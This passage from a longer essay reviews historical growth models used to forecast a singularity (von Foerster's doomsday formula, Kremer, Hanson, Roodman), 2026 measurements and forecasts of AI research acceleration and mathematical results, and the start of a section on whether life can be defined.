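Theory does not settle how strongly growth speeds itself up, so several researchers have tried to estimate this from history. They use world population or economic output as a rough measure of humanity's capacity to invent things.

### A doomsday that has passed

The best-known attempt to predict the date of a singularity from past growth has already proved wrong. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), published in *Science*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Its premise was that fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply more slowly as the bottle fills, but people can talk and cooperate, so a larger population might get better at keeping its members alive. The growth rate would then rise with the number of people.

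Their fitted formula is N = 1.79 × 10^11 / T^0.99, where N is world population and T is the number of years left until a fixed date. Population roughly doubles whenever T halves, and the formula gives an infinite population at T = 0. This corresponds to p close to 2 in the growth law of the previous section. The best fit for the date was 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years, and the formula was typically within 7 percent of the population estimates. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. The paper's full title gives the day as Friday, 13 November 2026. Von Foerster's birthday was 13 November, according to UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), a profile of his laboratory that calls the formula "tongue-in-cheek".

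The day passed with a little over eight billion people alive. The formula gives about 27 billion for as early as 2020.

It failed because greater wealth stopped leading to more births. For most of history, better ways of growing wheat or raising sheep led to more people, who then came up with further improvements. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, points out that this pattern has reversed in the last century or so, and women in most of the world now have fewer children as living standards rise. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, eight years after the paper appeared, and has since halved.

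The slowdown in growth didn't show in the population total for decades. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, about halfway to the date, there were still more people than the formula predicted. But by then the formula required growth of 3 percent a year, well above the 1968 peak. A curve can therefore keep matching the totals for a quarter of a century after the process behind it has changed, while the growth rate shows the change much earlier.

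Population can't be infinite, so the formula had to fail at some point. The data up to 1958 didn't show when it would fail, or whether growth would end in a slowdown or a collapse.

### Kremer's explanation

The economist Michael Kremer derived this pattern from two assumptions in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). The first is that a larger population should produce more ideas for everyone, because it has more potential inventors and one person's use of an idea doesn't prevent others from using it. The second is that, until recently, population grew to whatever size the available technology could support. Together these imply that the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, as von Foerster and colleagues had found. Kremer also found that, among societies with no technological contact with one another, those with larger initial populations later had faster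 technological change and population growth.

The economist Brad DeLong summarises Kremer's population figures in a paper hosted by Equitable Growth. The doubling times below follow from them.

| Period | Population, in millions | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 4 to 170 | 1,850 years |
| 1 to 1000 | 170 to 265 | 1,560 years |
| 1000 to 1500 | 265 to 425 | 730 years |
| 1500 to 1750 | 425 to 720 | 330 years |
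| 1750 to 1850 | 720 to 1,200 | 140 years |
| 1850 to 1950 | 1,200 to 2,500 | 94 years |

Most of the acceleration in the table comes after the year 1000. A smooth hyperbola could produce numbers like these, but so could a long period of slow growth followed by a single large change.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, who took the more gradual side in the debate with Yudkowsky, modelled world output over two million years as a series of separate growth modes, each with a constant doubling time, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and is heading for a doubling every 6.3 years under industry. The average error was 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. The closer fit is less impressive than it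 sounds, because his model has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has only two or three.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson estimates that the transition to farming took a few millennia and the transition to industry a few centuries. Both were gradual in that each spanned many generations. They were fast only relative to the preceding economy, which would have taken longer than that to double. These lengths are uncertain. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson describes growth as accelerating smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed 5,000 years ago.

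If the next growth mode is faster than industry by the same factor as earlier modes were faster than their predecessors, the economy will double every one to two and a half weeks. In an essay that Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list, Hanson described how this might begin. Suppose the world economy grows 6 percent in 2040 and the transition is as gradual as the industrial one, relative to the pace of the economy before it. Growth would be 8 percent in 2042, which people would notice, then 14 percent in 2043, 50 percent in 2044, 150 percent in 2045 and 500 percent in 2046. People who waited for clear evidence before preparing would have perhaps two or three years.

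Hanson thinks the most likely cause of another jump in growth is machines that can do nearly everything people do. By removing the limit on labour, they would restore the feedback loop between wealth and population that broke when richer families had fewer children. But his estimates of the jump's timing and speed rest on only two or three past transitions. In the May 2000 version of the paper, Hanson found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change was likely within a century. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote that the data only "weakly" suggest it.

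The model also matches recent data poorly. It puts the midpoint of the change to industry in 2020, when output should have been doubling every 12 or 13 years. Roodman's figures show that output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

### Roodman's date of 2047

Roodman also modeled growth as hyperbolic, but included random shocks. His data on world output start in 10,000 BC, with 4 million people living on the equivalent of $400 a year each, and end in 2019. Earlier researchers had treated plagues and wars as errors around a smooth curve. In Roodman's model, these events change the size of the economy and so affect all later growth. When he simulated history from the beginning, output exploded by 3000 BC in one run and still hadn't exploded by AD 5000 in others.

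In David Roodman's model, starting from actual output in 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side. The chance that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 10^69. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model also implies a 50 percent chance that the economy will be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2043. A version of *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* posted in May 2026 (Roodman 2026) still gives 2047.

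Roodman illustrates the mechanism with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and makes one unit of output. Reinvestment doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. If each input then grows by 4 units, from 2 to 6, output rises to 36. Many standard economic models avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate however rich the world becomes, an assumption he finds implausible.

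However, he doesn't expect infinite output in 2047, or ever. New technologies take time to spread, and any delay keeps output finite, though it could still become enormous. When he added natural resources that growth uses up to the model, output collapsed instead of exploding. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than its recent steady growth suggests, and that the range of possible futures is wide.

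Roodman also tested the model against dates left out of the fit. When he fitted it to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. When he repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, output was again above the 90th percentile. All four data points since 1990 were low. If the model were right, the highs and lows would be scattered at random. Their clustering suggests that the nineteenth century was a real break, as Hanson's account implies, and that the acceleration has since stopped, at least for now.

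### How good the ancient figures are

Ancient Rome and China took censuses, but for most places and periods no one counted the population. Estimates of past population and output also depend on one another. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a review of datasets, found that the economic historian Angus Maddison relied heavily on a 1978 population atlas for the centuries before 1500, and that DeLong built his output series on Kremer's population figures. Kremer had also used the atlas, and Hanson used DeLong's series. Agreement among these studies is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

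In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He concluded that growth certainly increased around the Industrial Revolution. But he found almost no evidence that this was part of a long hyperbolic trend, and a one-off change fits at least as well.

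As the table above shows, changing a single early population estimate can alter the apparent growth trend. If the population in the year 1 was 255 million instead of 170 million, it hardly grew over the next thousand years. Garfinkel's regression on population data up to 1700 gave a range of roughly 0.8 to 1.5 for the growth law's exponent p, which is consistent with ordinary exponential growth.

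Paul Christiano replied to Garfinkel that discarding the doubtful figures also discards evidence against a hyperbola. He added that growth since 1500, where the data are better, looks much more like continuous acceleration than like two exponentials joined. Garfinkel answered that a single transition lasting a few centuries would also look like continuous acceleration. He also argued that the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas probably boosted population in those centuries, and that this boost had little to do with any long-run law.

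Roodman conceded in his reply that the data are bad and that growth may have accelerated in episodes. He argued that this was little reason to be more confident that growth will stay steady, since Hanson's episodes also suggest a very large acceleration. This is fair, but the two accounts differ on what people would see beforehand. If growth follows a hyperbola, its rate should already be rising, whereas if acceleration comes in episodes, we can infer little from a century of steady growth about whether another episode is about to start. We can't tell from the ancient figures which account is right.

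### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil's chart of milestones runs from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, which he takes as evidence that evolution and technology form one accelerating process.

Critics object that the choice of milestones produces the line. If someone picks events from 4 billion, 400 million, 40 million and 4 million years ago, and so on, each gap is 90 percent of the time since the earlier event, and the points lie exactly on a straight line whatever happened in between. People tend to choose in roughly this way because they know more about recent events and make finer distinctions among them. They give the personal computer its own point but may give none to a hundred million years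 of bacterial evolution. The axes also make the points look closer to a line, since no gap between two past events can be longer than the time since the earlier one, and a chart covering nine or ten powers of ten makes large deviations look small.

Kurzweil responded by combining 15 lists of milestones from different sources, which produced much the same trend. This rules out that he picked the events to suit himself, but not that all the compilers shared a bias towards recent events. A better test is whether the date of convergence depends on when the list is compiled. If the bias explains the trend, a chronicler in 1500 with the same bias would have drawn a curve converging on 1500.

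Hanson considered the same worry, that such events are "arbitrary markers" picked from thousands, and proposed choosing them by whether they changed a growth rate. This rule excludes language, fire, writing and the steam engine. It is stricter than choosing famous events, but his longest series still switches from the distance between galaxies to the size of animal brains and then to human population and wealth, so no single quantity accelerates throughout. Kurzweil's chart is probably best treated as an illustration of his theory, not as evidence for it.

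### Jumps in particular technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Katja Grace and colleagues last substantially updated in 2020, is the main attempt to find out how often a technology leaps above its own trend. The researchers collected suggestions of inventions that might have caused a jump, chose measures of progress with available historical data, and compared each new record with the earlier trend. They expressed the difference in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

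The study covered 38 trends. Fifteen had at least one jump equal to a century or more of progress at the earlier rate. In 12 of these, the jump was robust, meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out from it. Ten events caused all of these robust jumps.

Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest jumps, raising the energy released per unit weight of explosive by about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. They don't seem to have clearly increased explosive power per dollar, though the evidence on cost is weak. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of sending a message across the ocean about 2,000 years ahead of its trend. But the researchers found no jump of even ten years in the energy of particle accelerators, deaths from syphilis after penicillin, or the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. Nor did they find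 one for AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system often described as a breakthrough, although the earlier trend covered only two years.

Large jumps appeared in 11 of the 16 trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as the height of a building, but in none of the six that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job. Large jumps may be easier to achieve when people can sacrifice everything else to improve one feature. If so, an AI system might improve sharply on one benchmark without a similar gain in general usefulness.

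A third of the trends had a large robust jump, but that share can't be taken as the chance of one in AI, because the researchers deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. They describe their result as a "loose upper bound" on the frequency in similar technologies. The trends also cover very different lengths of time. On average, a trend had 0.001 large robust jumps a year, or about a 3 percent chance over 30 years. The result can depend on the assumed shape of the trend, too. The size of British warships jumped repeatedly against an exponential trend, but never by more than ten years' worth of progress against a hyperbolic one.

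Measuring jumps in years also makes them look biggest where progress was slowest. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*, the tallest structures took seven thousand years to grow from five metres to thirteen, so almost any pyramid would have been centuries ahead of schedule. AI progresses much faster. If software efficiency doubles every three months, ten years of progress is 40 doublings, or a trillionfold improvement. A two-year jump would be too small for the study to count, but would still make software 256 times more efficient. The historical record therefore gives some reason to doubt that AI will leap a century ahead of its trend, but provides little evidence about the smaller jumps that could leave people short of time.

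## Measurements and forecasts of AI progress

AI companies and outside evaluators have recently published direct measurements of how fast AI is improving, and several of these rose faster in 2026 than before. The faster rise could reflect a one-off jump or a steeper trend. A jump leaves people less time to respond on one occasion, whereas a steeper trend leaves them less time before every later step.

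### The pace of research at Anthropic

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has had the closest look inside a leading developer. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

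METR's estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

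METR interprets the scores as a steeper trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, redrew the chart and suggested that scores jumped when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a new top family of models, and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. METR's assessment is evidence against a jump alone, but not against a jump followed by a moderately steeper trend. If dprkay is right, part of last year's gain won't recur.

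An intelligence explosion also requires AI to be the cause of the speed-up. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it, though other causes probably contributed in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not responsible. But researchers also need computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that accounting for this brings AI's share below half. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles the effective labour and the company also doubles its experimental computing power, progress doubles, whereas the extra labour alone would have raised it by only 46 percent.

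This affects how much we can infer from the speed-up about a software intelligence explosion, which has to continue on a fixed supply of chips. If Anthropic needed many more chips to get its twofold speed-up, it would get less from AI researchers once the supply stopped growing.

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". People are therefore still involved, and the measurements predate the full automation that theorists usually assume. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

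Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR says much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the result as Anthropic developing AI about twice as quickly as a year ago. METR's finding is narrower, since it concerns tasks with clear answers, and METR is unsure how closely performance on these tasks tracks wider ability.

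Measures of how much work AI does are a less reliable guide to the speed-up. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa's *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026), a research note for METR, argues that the figure still implies that coding agents have more than doubled what individual researchers get done. Even if each researcher gets twice as much done, the company's progress may not double unless experiments also speed up.

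### Test scores and pretraining loss

Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI progress that cover models from many companies, and found it in three. The change came when developers introduced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Scores jumped once and then rose two to three times as fast as before. Scores on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2, fit a single straight line. This test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such restricted conditions, so the acceleration may depend on what developers choose to train for.

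The inputs to AI development have grown more steadily. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published by OpenAI, argues that companies should compare their progress using a different kind of measure, perplexity, which reflects how well a language model predicts text. A language model first learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of text. Researchers then give it text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so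 better predictions lower both. According to the paper, companies should use perplexity because most methods in modern AI harness the intelligence that comes from this kind of prediction.

OpenAI released loss figures for 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5, tested on code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures and finds that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. With loss measured in natural logarithms, the probability a model typically gives to the right token used to rise by about 2 percent a year and now rises by about 17 percent. The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources used in training, would suggest a slowdown.

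The sevenfold figure is so large partly because the earlier trend was nearly flat. Zvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, but the gains came from reasoning and later stages of training.

The change in 2026 may also have a mundane explanation. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), it was widely known that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of worked-out ideas, and used computing power it already had. The loss would fall quickly until the company caught up, then more slowly. gw doesn't claim to know that this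 happened, but treats it as the default explanation. It seems at least as plausible as a lasting acceleration, since all the evidence for the steeper line comes from less than a year.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts it, but OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text. The figures may also not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens.

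If the steeper line is real, ten months at the new rate produce roughly as much improvement as six years at the old one, which would put loss about five years ahead of its trend. That is not yet a jump by the standard AI Impacts used for other technologies, which excluded anything less than ten years ahead of trend.

Loss can fall seven times as fast without AI improving seven times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were about the same but whose capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards models for succeeding at tasks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same point about what loss leaves out. Kaplan also published Anthropic's curve, which falls over time as OpenAI's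 does.

METR has since tried to explain why OpenAI's loss figures break from their trend while two broader capability indexes don't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative hypothesis, published on December 5, that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more tokens. A model that predicts text better but gains less from reasoning at length might score no higher overall than the old trend predicts. Until someone tests this hypothesis, the loss data are better evidence of a change in OpenAI's pretraining than of a change in the pace of AI as a whole.

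### Choosing good experiments

Neither loss nor general test scores measure whether AI can do the part of research that needs judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this with eight unpublished AI research problems, such as selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same in every attempt, wrote and ran the code, so that a model could not do well just by being a good programmer. Each attempt could use a single AI chip for at most 40 hours.

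Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard. They compared how much chip time the models and the experts needed to reach the same score. If an expert needs 20 hours of chip time and a model needs 10, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

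The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But in the same attempts, the quality of the final results, regardless of how long the models took, has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration.

Both results can be true because progress on a problem usually slows as the easy improvements run out. Suppose an expert scores 90 after 20 hours and 100 after 40. A model whose score is 11 percent higher throughout reaches 100 in 20 hours instead of 40, which doubles its multiplier even though its final result is only 11 percent better. The multiplier matters more for theories in which a shortage of chips for experiments limits progress, since a model with twice the multiplier reaches the same score in half the time on the same chip. The final score matters more for predicting whether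 AI will find things that people would not.

The three-month figure is also imprecise. Its confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 5 months, which corresponds to annual growth from about fivefold to more than a hundredfold. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked answers. A researcher at an AI company also has to decide which problems are worth working on, often without knowing for months whether the choice was right.

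### Solved problems in mathematics

The clearest jump has been in mathematics. In mid-2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

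djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 mathematicians or AI had resolved. The total for the previous six months was 32, more than for 1992 to 2025 combined. The record for any earlier year was four. In AI Impacts' terms, this is at least 33 years ahead of the trend, enough to count as a jump though not as one of its century-long ones.

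Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples (single cases that refute a general statement) made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. AI is therefore not only good at searching for counterexamples, which would be less impressive. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count a similar share in OpenAI's release of October 6, with 78 counterexamples among 372 results. OpenAI fully solved 63 percent of the problems in that release and special cases of another 27 percent. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

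The number of famous problems AI has solved could jump even if its underlying ability grew steadily. Suppose most of these problems require an ability between 90 and 110 on some scale, and AI gains 20 points a year. AI would solve almost none of them for years, then most of them within about a year. Yudkowsky used a similar example to argue that a smooth curve could still surprise people. We can't tell from the count alone whether the models improved steadily or suddenly.

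OpenAI posed about 4,000 hard problems to get its 372 results, which is some evidence that AI still fails at most of them. At the recent rate, the list of 100 would run out in about another year, and the count would then stop rising regardless of any further progress in AI.

### The slower spread of effects

AI's effects on what people use have been smaller than its gains on tests. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match.

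Part of the reason may be that passing a test is easier than doing acceptable work. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes it examined, all of which had passed an automated test. Code also needs reviewers, and companies have to decide what it is for. Pethokoukis (2026) argued in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that a new record for how long AI could work alone would not by itself persuade American companies to let it do so.

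The gap is even larger for the new mathematics, where people may take years to apply a theorem that AI proves in an afternoon. Shortly after OpenAI's October release, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that none of the results had any known direct practical implications. Aaronson thinks some would eventually have practical value if mathematicians understood the ideas in them, which is how mathematics usually becomes useful.

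The best-known argument that such delays will continue is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and the stage in which people adopt those products and, more slowly, reorganise work around them. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and production lines, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over a similar period, and most slowly where mistakes could kill people. The mathematical results and test scores do not refute this forecast, because it is compatible with very fast progress in the laboratory.

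AI companies' revenue growth suggests that customers have taken up AI far faster than factory owners took up electric motors. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. By Todd's later count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had an annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026.

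But the acceleration may come from combining companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company starts with revenue of 90 and triples every year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. The combined growth rate then levels off near tenfold a year unless something else changes. Revenue also measures what customers pay for AI, which can rise well before they reorganise their work or produce much more with it.

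The evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI's effects lag behind its capabilities, but not yet their prediction of how long the delay will last. Their essay is less than two years old, and the prediction covers decades. AI might also shorten the delay by doing some of the testing, review and redesign that now cause it. Because of the delay, most people will probably encounter new things that don't fit categories such as life some time after researchers do. That gives the public longer to adjust, but is less help to the specialists and regulators who have to deal with the first cases.

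### Forecasts and their record

Forecasts are weaker evidence than measurements because they depend on a forecaster's judgement about whether a trend will continue. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI and found that most groups had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record on other questions, did worst, as did the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders expected slightly too much.

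The superforecasters had predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that level by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best models scored 94 percent by September.

A forecaster could reasonably move a forecast somewhat earlier in response. But these questions were about test scores and revenue over a short period, and someone who was right about them could still be wrong about a takeoff. Von Foerster's population formula also worked well until the process behind it changed.

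Current predictions about the larger events differ widely. Digg reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, puts the probability of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent. Legg uses the term to mean, roughly, an AI agent that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. In a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

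Legg and Erdil could both be right. A system that matches a typical person would meet Legg's criterion but might not be able to run a chip factory or outdo the best AI researchers. Much of Erdil's longer estimate is the time from that point to the automation of everything else. Chalmers kept his premises separate for the same reason.

Formal models help show what a forecast depends on. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model that includes how quickly AI's research judgement improves. Before the TasteVal results, it gave a 51 percent chance of a "taste-only singularity", in which improvements in judgement are enough to keep progress accelerating. Its median date for superintelligence was mid-2030. When Jaffe and Sherburn substituted their three-month trend, the chance rose to 88 percent and the median date moved to late 2028. They call the substitution naive. It assumes that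 the trend continues and that eight well-defined problems represent research at the leading companies. A new estimate of one quantity, based on less than a year of data, moved the date by more than a year and a half. A simpler model by Kwa, with eight parameters, predicted in February 2026 that AI would automate 99 percent of AI research by about 2032.

Forecasters who work at AI companies have better information but also a stake in the answer. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of advances like the one in mathematics could come in training algorithms as early as 2027. The mathematical results make this more believable than it would have been a year ago. However, a mathematician can often check a proof without running anything, whereas a new training method may work in a small experiment and fail in a large one.

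The best-known gradualist account is *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), an essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman wrote that the takeoff had already started and that the singularity "happens bit by bit", with people amazed by each new ability and then coming to expect it. He also predicted that systems able to find new insights would probably arrive in 2026, which the mathematical discoveries have borne out.

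The essay's case for gradual change is mainly about how the change would feel. Altman raises the possibility that AI could let researchers do a decade's work in a year or even a month, which would be abrupt by most standards. He compares progress to an exponential curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, wherever one stands on it. The comparison describes well how people get used to new technology, but they can get used to a change without having had time to make decisions about it. djbinder describes most mathematicians as shocked and disoriented by the new mathematics, which also counts somewhat against Altman.

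### Which kinds of abruptness the measurements support

The measurements fit a steeper trend better than a jump. Jumps have appeared in narrower measures, especially the count of solved problems, while broader indexes have mostly risen faster without jumping far ahead. AI Impacts found a similar pattern in older technologies. Models that write out their reasoning are a partial exception, since Epoch's broader measures rose suddenly when those models arrived.

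Some evidence also suggests that the singularity could be abrupt, in the sense of arriving with little warning. Most forecasters underestimated AI progress, and companies hold information that the public doesn't have. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. If a developer can miss its own warning sign, outsiders could easily learn about an important change months late. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have now published their loss curves, which makes it harder for a large change in pretraining to go unnoticed.

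AI progress has so far not been confined to one company. OpenAI and Anthropic have both produced major mathematical results, and Epoch found faster progress across models from several companies. This is closer to Hanson's picture than to Yudkowsky's. The pattern would stop being reassuring if one company automated its research first and then pulled away from the others, but nobody has yet had a chance to observe whether that would happen.

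The measurements provide almost no test of how long a takeoff would last. Davidson and Houlden gave about a 60 percent chance that full automation of AI research would produce three years of progress in one year. METR estimates that Anthropic makes about two years of progress in one year, while people still do much of the important work. That is some evidence that partial automation already helps, but it doesn't show how much more full automation would add.

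The measurements also cannot yet show whether growth is hyperbolic. METR's fit to the loss data and Jaffe and Sherburn's fit to the compute multiplier each consist of two straight lines, a shallower one followed by a steeper one. This pattern is consistent with exponential growth that has moved to a higher rate, but also with the beginning of growth whose rate keeps rising. To tell them apart, researchers would need to see the doubling time shorten again, preferably at a company whose supply of chips had stopped growing.

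## Whether life can be defined now

Life can stop being definable only if people can define it today, and many of those who have tried doubt that they can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers have proposed perhaps thousands of competing definitions and are not close to agreeing on one.

Whether life can be defined now depends largely on the kind of definition wanted. Philosophers usually look for a set of conditions that every living thing meets in full and nothing else does, so a single counterexample, even an imaginary one, refutes the definition. Scientists often settle for an operational definition, which specifies what to look for in a particular line of research and can remain useful despite a few exceptions.

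A word can fail the philosophers' test and still be definable in a looser sense, if some rule sorts cases well enough for a stated purpose. Abbott and Persson point out in *The problem of defining life* (2026) that the Oxford English Dictionary has over 5,000 words on "chair", which children learn from a few examples. Biologists also use several definitions of "species", because the usual one, based on which animals can interbreed, doesn't work for bacteria.

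### Three kinds of definition and their exceptions

Biology textbooks usually describe life by listing its features, typically including energy use, growth and development, reproduction, evolutionary adaptation, and homeostasis (keeping internal conditions steady). A mule uses energy, grows and keeps its temperature steady, but it is almost always sterile.

Abbott, a biologist, and Persson, a philosopher, add that such lists mix features of individuals with features of populations. A horse can grow, but only a population of horses can evolve, and a population doesn't develop from an embryo into an adult, so strictly speaking neither meets the whole list. One fix is to require only that a thing come from a line of things that reproduce. This counts the mule as alive again but also makes a red blood cell harder to exclude.

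The best-known short definition of life is NASA's working definition, which the biochemist Gerald Joyce published in 1994: "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". The word "chemical" excludes computer programs, including those in Thomas Ray's Tierra project, which copy themselves with changes and compete for memory. Ray considered them living creatures. Mules also fail the definition if it applies to individuals. Viruses evolve quickly but can reproduce only inside a host cell, so they meet the definition if the "system" includes their hosts, but not if it is the virus alone.

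Abbott and Persson consider Joyce's definition too broad, since almost anything could be a chemical system, and too narrow, since an artificial cell is unlikely to have evolved by natural selection. The second objection is weak because the definition requires only that a system be capable of evolving, which a newly assembled cell could be.

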